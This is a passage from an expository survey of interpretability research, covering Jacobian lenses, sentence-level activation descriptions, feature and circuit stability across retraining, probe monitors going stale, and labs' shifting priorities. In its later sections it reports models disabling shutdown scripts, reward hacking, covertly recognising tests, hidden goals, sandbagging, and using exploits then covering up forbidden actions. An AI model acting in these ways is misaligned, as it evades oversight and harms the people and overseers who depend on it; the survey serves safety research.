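The J-lens can name only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and a reader has to guess that they belong together. The model's vocabulary therefore affects what researchers can find. Qwen has single tokens for some longer Chinese expressions, and Nanda's team found the token for "what does it mean" on lines whose genre was unclear, such as the opening of a poem. Suppressing this and similar tokens made the model worse at working out the context. An English vocabulary may have no single token for this step.

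A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. If "user", "lying" and "model" appear together, we can't tell who is supposed to be lying to whom. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or concepts they failed to recognise.

Readouts from roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise. One experiment suggested that the layer where they become readable marks a real change in the model. It blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend, but from about layer 38 it switched sharply from one country to the other. Much of this measurement didn't use the lens. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for evidence of such a switch, which they regard as a sign, in people, that information is entering the workspace.

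Some of the noise in the early layers nonetheless comes from the J-lens itself. *R-lens* describes a version of it that treats certain non-linear parts of the network as constant when calculating the Jacobians, so that errors build up less. After "Michael Jordan", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with this version, but only at layer 20 with the J-lens. The new version gave no advantage on the smallest models tested.

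Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, added a further improvement in October. Some token positions produce very noisy Jacobians, which spoil a simple average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations into clusters, calculates an average Jacobian J_ℓ,c for each cluster c, and combines them with learned weights α_c:

J++_ℓ = Σ_c α_c J_ℓ,c

In practice, the weights mostly serve to discard bad clusters. The J++ lens also includes the change from the R-lens and filters out spurious tokens. In preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version. It still uses one matrix per layer, so it has the same difficulty with concepts that need more than one token.

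How well the method works may also depend on the model. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, an early language model. The logit lens ranked the right answer higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested, and using 150 texts instead of 30 to calculate the Jacobians made little difference. Gurnee and colleagues studied much larger models and don't know how the J-space changes with model size.

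For safety, the lens's most important limit is that so much processing happens outside the J-space. A model with a strongly trained habit of misbehaving may act on it as automatically as it breaks lines at the right column. If a model is covertly underperforming, words such as "deliberately" and "fail" in the readout would be some evidence that it decided to, but their absence wouldn't rule that out.

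### Describing activations in sentences

Other tools avoid the limit of one word at a time by producing whole sentences. Researchers can insert an activation into a prompt that asks the model to describe it, or train a model to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder instead learns to turn an activation into text and then rebuild the activation from that text alone. If D writes the description and R rebuilds the vector, the reconstruction error is

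‖h − R(D(h))‖²

This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a passage of text in place of the list of feature strengths. The text can express relationships, such as who is lying to whom. Gurnee and colleagues warn that all these methods require much more compute than the J-lens and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the activations.

This can happen because the reconstruction error doesn't penalize invented details that R ignores. Suppose an activation represents a spider, and the description mentions a spider in a garden shed. If R ignores the shed when it rebuilds the vector, the error is the same as it would be without the shed. Someone reading the description can't tell which part came from the activation. A ranked list of words can also mislead, but it comes from a fixed calculation and doesn't add a story connecting the words.

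In tests with an automated auditor, the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings, according to Nanda. It was much worse at detecting unexpected changes of language and reward hacking, where a model games its grading. Nanda isn't sure the tests' answer key was right, because it depended on natural language autoencoders. The J-lens and natural language autoencoders also agreed to some extent about when a model recognised that it was being tested. This agreement makes both somewhat more credible, but they could share the same mistakes because both rely on how the model represents words.

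Researchers can check a description by deleting a claim from it and seeing whether the rebuilt activation gets worse. If it doesn't, the reconstruction gives no support for that claim. A worse reconstruction shows that the words carried some information about the activation, but R may use them as a code that doesn't match what a reader takes them to mean. Researchers would still have to change the corresponding part of the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied.

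## Whether findings survive retraining, fine-tuning and new models

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, but the company has since released Haiku 4.5, and we can't assume the newer model adds the same way. Developers release new models every few months and keep adjusting the ones already in use, so researchers may finish explaining a network after most people have stopped using it.

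A finding about a neural network may no longer hold after any of four kinds of change. Developers can retrain the same design with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. They can also continue training the network on the same kind of text, fine-tune it for something more specific, or replace it with a new model. Some of the tools researchers use also depend on seeds, so their results can differ even when the network stays the same.

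### Two dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same block of neurons in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order; only their starting weights differed. If the model had one true list of features and autoencoders could find it, both should have learned the same features.

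Feature 5 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other, so the researchers first had to match them. They compared directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)

An algorithm then paired every feature with one in the other dictionary to maximize the average similarity. The researchers ran it once on the directions that detect features and once on those that rebuild the activations. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

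By this rule, the dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had good descriptions, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner responded to fragments of longer words. So a convincing label is little evidence that another run would find the same feature.

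In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average. The figure may be higher partly because their dictionaries were smaller, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger ones agree less. The features that almost never recurred were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

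Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). No direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so they share no features by the 0.7 rule. Yet each set can describe every vector in the same three-dimensional space. The seed often seems to affect how an autoencoder divides up a region more than which region it finds.

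Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic and report a consistency of 0.80 on a language model's activations. That figure is the average similarity of matched features, so we can't compare it directly with 30% or 42%. For example, if 60% of pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% of the features would count as shared.

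Song and colleagues recommend TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a sparsity penalty. On artificial data with known features, TopK autoencoders scored 0.97 for recovering the right directions, while the standard kind scored 0.63. But Paulo and Belrose found that on real models TopK autoencoders agreed with each other less than those with a penalty, so it isn't clear which design is more consistent. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the features are the model's own, because the same training objective could push every run towards the same artificial feature.

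*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared versions of a tiny Pythia model trained from different seeds. Their ability to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words developed in much the same way during training, but the attention heads that mattered most for it were in different layers.

### Attention heads that change jobs

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. EleutherAI, the non-profit that trained these models, saved 154 copies of each over 300 billion tokens of training. At each stage, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

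One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia 160M, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others pass this information on. Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The heads that performed these functions changed during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, so it had this role for less than a tenth of the training run. The main successor head, which helps with sequences such as 11, 12, lost its role near the end of training, just as a head in another layer gained it. The model's performance stayed about the same. Labels based on one saved copy of the model would have been wrong for a later one.

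Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm had changed by measuring how much each of its steps depended on the expected kind of attention head. They divided the effect of disabling those heads by the effect of disabling every component that could influence the step. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, and it didn't shift dramatically once the circuit had formed. The larger models used nearly the same algorithm, although their circuits had more components.

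This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same while the parts that carry it out change, but Tigges and colleagues tracked the whole algorithm for only one simple task. All the models also came from one family and were trained on the same text. The researchers warn that harder tasks allow more possible algorithms and might give different results.

If different models can run the same algorithm on different components, looking for the same attention head in another model is too strict a test. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) instead describes a method that learns a map from the important components of one model to those of another, so that a known circuit in the first can help predict the circuit in the second.

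### What fine-tuning changes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The prompt lists the object in each of seven boxes, and the model must complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that did the task as well as the whole model. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of all other heads with averages.

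| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model correct | With the 72 heads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right. In all four models, the circuit worked by tracking the position of the correct object in the text. Copying activations from a fine-tuned circuit into the original model improved its answers, which suggests the two models use those activations in compatible ways.

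But the old circuit doesn't account for everything in the models that learned arithmetic. When Prakash and colleagues searched those models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly included the original 72. Someone who checked only the known heads would have missed most of the added heads.

The connections between a circuit's components can also change even when the components stay the same. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning on three mathematical tasks changed a circuit's connections two to three times as much as its components.

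Another approach is to look directly for differences between the models before and after fine-tuning. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models at once. Each feature j has one strength fⱼ for a given text, but a separate direction in each model:

base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

chat activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

If a feature's base direction has a length of zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model, as though fine-tuning had created it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this can be an illusion caused by the sparsity penalty:

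penalty = Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

When a concept is present but weak in the base model, training may shrink its base direction to zero because this lowers the penalty more than it reduces accuracy. Training can also split a shared concept into two features, one for the base model and one for the chat model, because the total penalty is the same. A shared feature with a strength of 1 and two directions of length 1 adds 2 to the penalty, while the two separate features add 1 each.

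To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much each supposedly new feature helped to reconstruct the base model's activations. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 "chat-only" features were not specific to the chat model. A crosscoder that kept only the strongest features, with no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem. Its chat-only features included some for false statements by the user and for several kinds of refusal.

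Even the better crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model has started to use in new situations. If the concept is old, an earlier description of it might still be correct. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses narrower fine-tuning, where the differences are small. It identified features that affected the changed behaviour in all ten of its test models, and found no clear set of such features when the models didn't meaningfully differ.

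### How quickly probes go stale

Developers increasingly use probes to monitor models for harmful requests and other problems. A probe reads one model's activations, and the developer may update that model without updating the probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models and tested them again after 12 kinds of update. Duan scored them with the detection measure from the steering comparison, on which guessing gives 0.5, and counted a drop of at least 0.05 as large and a score below 0.70 as unusable.

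| Update | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Storing numbers less precisely (quantization) | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model with LoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Performance dropped sharply in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar but harmless ones. Fine-tuning usually left the relevant information in the activations but moved it. Suppose harmful requests used to raise a layer's first activation by 1, and now raise the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.6. The overall difference is as large as before, but a probe that reads only the first activation detects less of it. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 stale probes by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any labelled examples.

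A new model usually has different coordinates altogether, and often a different number of them. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by giving every model the same few hundred example texts, called anchors. They describe each new text by the angles between its activation vector and those of the anchors:

angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

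For instance, one model might represent a text as (1, 0) and an anchor as (0, 1), while another uses (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The coordinates differ, but the angle is 90 degrees in both. A probe that takes only these angles as input can work on another model without retraining. The researchers combine the activations from all layers before measuring the angles, so they don't have to decide which layers of the models correspond.

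On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing. For predicting the right answer to an exam question, the score fell from 96.2 to 95.9 out of 100. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, it fell from 89.1 to 72.5, which leaves about 58% of the advantage. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model could easily detect the property. A developer therefore still needs some labelled examples from the new model to check whether an old probe works on it.

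*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) applies a similar idea to steering vectors. It averages the direction for a behaviour over several models, then reconstructs that direction in an unseen model using only that model's activations on the anchors.

### Old dictionaries on changed models

Feature dictionaries seem to survive further training better than probes do, at least by the usual measures. *SAEPO* (2026) kept an autoencoder fixed while training a small Qwen model on mathematics and code with reinforcement learning. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 features most often active at the start were still among the top 1,000 at the end. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that autoencoders trained on a base model worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as ones trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

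How much of an old dictionary's error comes from its age? *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which concerns models that learn from their own output, gives a definition:

staleness = error of the old dictionary on the changed model − error of the best new dictionary

The subtraction is needed because the changed model may be harder to describe with any dictionary. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measured the share of variation that an official Gemma 3 autoencoder failed to explain. This share rose from 1.1% to 2.4% after a pruning method called Wanda deleted half of the model's weights. Deleting the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7%. Without a new dictionary for comparison, we can't tell how much of the error is staleness.

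None of these measures shows whether the labels are still right. A feature can be active as often as before even though the model now uses it for something else, and the old dictionary may reconstruct a new concept by combining old features. The most frequently active features are also the easiest test, because rare ones are less reproducible to begin with.

### Explanation by training history

The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra thinks her field pays too much attention to finished networks. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts a famous remark about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". Stochastic gradient descent is the standard procedure for adjusting weights during training. Biologists explain some parts of an animal as remnants of features that were useful to its ancestors, and she argues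 that networks may also contain remnants from earlier in their training.

Her example is neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats. If μ is a neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ′ its average for all the others, its selectivity is

(μ − μ′) / (μ + μ′)

A neuron whose average activation is 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained an image network with a penalty on selectivity, and its accuracy rose by more than 2%, even though selective neurons seem essential for classifying images.

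Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied how these neurons arise in ResNet-50, another image network. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, but in the early and middle layers most of the rise was gone a few passes later. Deleting selective neurons did more damage in this early period than later, and in the finished network it did less damage than deleting random ones. The selective neurons that remained in these layers seem to be left over from a crude solution the network used at first.

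The history also complicates Saphra's claim that preventing selective neurons improves performance. When Ranadive and colleagues suppressed selectivity from the start of training, ResNet-50 ended up significantly less accurate. Suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Selective neurons were therefore useful for learning, even though the finished network hardly needed them except in the last layers, where they remained important throughout.

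Deleting neurons from finished networks had already shown that many selective neurons were dispensable. The training history explained why they existed. Training history can also strengthen a causal claim. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, describes a language model that suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax and soon afterwards improved at grammar. Researchers changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement. Cammarata's revised reading of polysemantic neurons also relies on watching them develop.

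The main obstacle is that companies rarely release copies of their models saved during training, and outsiders can seldom compare more than one training run of a large model. Biderman and colleagues accept that developers also need quick fixes for finished models, but they want a theory that predicts what a training procedure will produce. Such a theory would apply to every model made with that procedure, including future ones.

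### Which claims last longest

Biderman and colleagues think a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes a network at the wrong level, because another network or a later copy may use a different neuron. This is reasonable if the aim is a science of language models. But a developer who wants to remove a behaviour from one model needs to know which components produce it now. Claims about components are still worth making if researchers say exactly which version of the model they studied.

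Claims about algorithms seem to last longer, though the best evidence covers few tasks, and networks trained on modular addition can learn different algorithms. General regularities about training apply more broadly still. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, form after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of very different sizes, around the time the models get better at learning from examples in the prompt. But later studies found that this ability can be temporary, and that models rely less on induction heads for tasks they have memorised. A regularity can also fail in a new model, as happened when GPT-6 Astra gained control over its written reasoning during reinforcement learning.

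Methods probably last longest, because researchers can apply them again to each new model. Anyone who knows how to train a probe can train another when the old one fails. But this is knowledge of how to study networks, and researchers learn about a new network only by applying the method to it. The method may also not work on another model, as the failed replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 suggests.

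Repeating every measurement after every update would be a lot of work. Duan recommends rechecking probes after fine-tuning by default. He also found that information available before an update, such as the type of update and what the probe detects, helps predict which probes will fail. A developer with limited time could check the probes most likely to fail first.

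## Why two laboratories moved away from complete reverse-engineering

Reverse-engineering means taking a finished product apart to learn how it works. Nanda and colleagues came close to doing this for a network that adds numbers, and some researchers hoped to do it eventually for large language models. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described Anthropic's research at the time as groundwork for mechanistic interpretability, with superposition as the first obstacle to remove.

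Two of the best-known interpretability teams have given up complete explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025, and Anthropic's followed on 3 December 2026. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, already thought the most ambitious vision for interpretability was probably dead, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview.

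### DeepMind's pragmatic approach

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, start from a practical aim, which they call a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that resembles the problem they ultimately want to solve. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only if these fail.

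The two laboratories give two kinds of reason for the change. The first is disappointment with complete reverse-engineering. Feature dictionaries still leave large errors. When researchers delete a component, other components often compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Models also do more of their work over long chains of thought and through software tools, so no single pass through the network contains the whole computation. The second is that current models behave in ways worth investigating now, such as recognising tests or gaming their grading. Researchers can also train a model to have a known hidden goal and check whether a method finds it.

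The researchers' main example of useful work based on very incomplete understanding is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their own example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a command-line environment and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation, but the model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining any activations.

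### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and its results did a lot to change its mind. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not seen in training. On these unfamiliar prompts, a probe built on a few interpretable autoencoder features did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which also needed less compute. The team had expected the opposite, because an ordinary probe may learn accidental patterns in its training examples, such as their wording.

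In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoder probes in conditions that might favour them, such as having few labelled examples or many wrong labels. On average, simpler probes did better in every condition. Adding autoencoder probes to a collection of other methods gave no consistent improvement either. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say that promising results repeatedly misled them, and that the advantage disappeared each time they found a strong enough simple method for comparison.

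In AxBench, too, simple probes were much better than autoencoders at detecting known concepts. Other measurements also give reason for doubt:

| Test | Result for sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| Recovering known features from artificial data | 7–9% of them, for three of four leading designs |
| Explaining the variance in the same data | About 71% |
| Replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction | Prediction as poor as with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the training compute |

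The first two results come from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Both can be true because a dictionary may cover the right region of activation space with the wrong directions. Song and colleagues had reported much better recovery on their own artificial data, so recovery probably depends on how researchers generate the data. The last figure is a 2024 estimate from *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Nanda replied that it is hard to convert accurately into compute.

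When a simpler tool beats a complicated one, the result counts against the complicated tool if people recommended it for that job. The result is less direct evidence about whether autoencoders find concepts that a model uses. The belief that they do was a reason to expect better detection, so the failure should lower our confidence in it somewhat. But the features could be real even if the autoencoder loses other information that the probe needs.

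A fair comparison must also consider that training a probe requires knowing what to look for and having labelled examples of it. If a developer has accurate probes for ten known problems and a model develops an eleventh, none of the probes is designed to detect it, but an autoencoder may have a feature for it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that this distinction explains why some studies find autoencoders useful and others don't.

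The DeepMind team largely agrees. Researchers it supervised were studying made-up answers when they came across autoencoder features that indicated whether a model had learned facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model produce a made-up answer, or respond "I don't know" to an easy question. But work aimed at discovery also needs simple methods for comparison. In one exercise, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other teams tried to find it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues point out that the teams' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search.

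DeepMind gave autoencoders lower priority but did not call them useless. Anthropic was still publishing new versions of them in *Circuits Updates – June 2026*, including one that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Anthropic's priorities a year later

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

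Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have shown that models' written reasoning reveals less, so Lindsey wants to improve and deploy methods that monitor models by inspecting their activations directly. One such method, natural language autoencoders, has already revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so during its pre-release audit, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from May and June 2026.

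The work on causes responds to incidents in which Claude and other models used cyber exploits against real people and systems, or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation influenced the decision, and they have to explain their findings to the public. Lindsey's team has contributed to published investigations of several such incidents.

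Both teams now put practical safety problems first, but a year of progress in AI has changed which methods look practical. In 2025, reading the chain of thought was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown. The same method could fail on a model that writes down less of its reasoning, and researchers would then have a better reason to use a complicated tool. That would be consistent with DeepMind's recommendation to use the simplest method that works.

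### What the teams still want to understand

DeepMind's team now includes work that uses a model's internals without explaining them, and work that explains behaviour without looking inside:

| | To explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Using weights and activations | Tracing a circuit | Steering, or monitoring with probes |
| Using only text and behaviour | Reading the chain of thought, or changing the prompt | Ordinary machine learning |

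When the aim is to explain something, Nanda, Engels and colleagues ask for a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply. This standard fits the account of understanding as control, although some of their tests also require identifying causes. They suspect that networks have some readable structure that determines the main features of their behaviour, along with many messier rules of thumb that affect performance. They are willing to leave most of these rules unexplained.

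They still support some basic science but disagree about how much. They advise researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited time, often two weeks, and then look for a test of what they have found. One project compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of sentences in which the reasoning model reconsidered its work, such as those beginning with "Wait". The base model could also reconsider fairly well once it was given that first word. The researchers therefore had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should go back. The combination recovered much of the reasoning model's performance, which is good evidence that training had taught the reasoning model when to use an ability the base model already had.

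Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise from their training. Lindsey wants to describe model cognition at several levels of abstraction, so an account in terms of plans or character could count as understanding even if it doesn't list the neurons involved. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" is, meaning the character a chatbot plays. After a month or two, the researchers found that the direction along which their measurements varied most seemed to represent this character. They could only then test a practical question, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to manipulate. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that requiring a proxy task from the start might have ended the project early.

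### The case for a complete explanation

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published four days after DeepMind's announcement. Gao compares current methods to finding a bug by making a program print a few values at a time. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program as it runs, can reveal mistaken assumptions that the programmer hadn't thought to check. Gao expects knowledge of mechanisms to help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be scheming.

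In November 2025, OpenAI introduced sparse-weight transformers, an attempt to train models that people can understand this thoroughly. In an ordinary transformer, almost every part is connected to many others. Most of the weights in the new models are zero, so each part has few connections. Tracing a result back three steps involves a billion paths if every part takes input from 1,000 others, but only 1,000 paths if every part takes input from ten.

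Gao compares the results with a well-known 2022 account of the circuit a model uses to complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to". That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or at least 1,600 channels, and left out the blocks of neurons. The circuits in the new models needed only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity.

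The new circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test. If researchers replace everything outside a circuit with averages over sentences about John and Mary, the averages may still contain information those sentences share, such as the presence of two names. OpenAI instead averaged over the model's general training text, which removes most of that information.

This is progress towards complete explanations, but the comparison is between different models, and OpenAI trained its own to be easier to read. Even in those models, a neuron or connection chosen at random is much harder to interpret than the ones in the published circuits. Gao also says every existing method scores zero on the strictest available measures. The approach can't itself scale to the largest models. Gao hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and use the patterns in it to study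 larger ones.

A critical reply to Gao questions whether "full understanding" is possible. A large model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. If Gao would accept answers that are just more reliable than those from other methods, the goal is closer to DeepMind's than it sounds. Another reply points out that AI systems may be able to do much of the work. Cammarata, whose essay on readable neurons appeared ten months later, also expects many AI agents to run experiments on circuits.

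### What a good score can show

A proxy task is useful only if success on it would make researchers more confident about their real aim. Suppose a lie detector flags a model whenever its reasoning contains an admission such as "I should lie now". If 80 of the 100 lies in a test set include such an admission, the detector catches 80% of the lies, but it would catch none from a model that never writes such admissions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues use a similar example to warn against trusting a proxy too far, and recommend looking regularly for ways in which success on the proxy could fail to reflect progress toward the real aim.

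*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach has a deeper problem because it will lead researchers to pursue high scores instead of understanding. Interpretability requires more resources than methods that only use a model's text, yet researchers who take this approach judge both by the same scores. The paper predicts that they will keep whichever methods score best, whether or not those methods explain anything.

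DeepMind replies that the task can itself be a test of understanding, such as predicting what removing the refusal direction will do. This works only if rival explanations predict different results. For example, the two accounts of the XOR neurons predicted the same normal outputs, so predicting those outputs correctly was no reason to prefer either account.

Researchers also have to be careful about which number they try to improve. When Lindsey's team steered Sonnet 4.5, it made sense to look for vectors that suppressed the model's recognition of tests. If the team had instead chosen the vectors that produced the most harmful behaviour, they would have learned little about the model from that behaviour.

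Important findings can also take a long time to become useful. A commenter on DeepMind's post asks how Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University site, gives examples from AI, such as the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for another type of language model. These cases show that research driven by curiosity is sometimes useful, but a list of successes doesn't show how often. The DeepMind team concedes that basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs. It argues only that the field already has plenty of people who prefer such work, so the next researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem.

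### Usefulness on the next model

Gao also argues that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail. DeepMind's own shutdown study supports this concern about relying on methods without knowing why they work. The clearer instruction always stopped Gemini from resisting, but the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after receiving it. The DeepMind team could only guess at the reason because it had no access to those models' internals.

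But Duan's realigned probes show that a repair doesn't always require an explanation. Knowledge of a mechanism can also go out of date, as when attention heads stopped performing their functions during the training of Pythia.

DeepMind's team expects methods to carry over better than particular findings, so it prefers to test methods on the most advanced models it can. It doubts that tiny models are a good guide, since a researcher may explain quirks that larger models don't share. This doubt also applies to OpenAI's sparse models. Gao thinks that recurring patterns in small models will help with larger ones, but gives no measurements showing that an understood method lasts longer than one chosen by trial and error.

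Researchers could test this when a developer updates a model. One group would study the mechanism behind a set of probes and steering vectors, while another would see only how well they had worked before. Before the update, both groups would predict which ones would stop working. If the first group did no better, it would be hard to justify the extra work on the grounds that understanding lasts longer.
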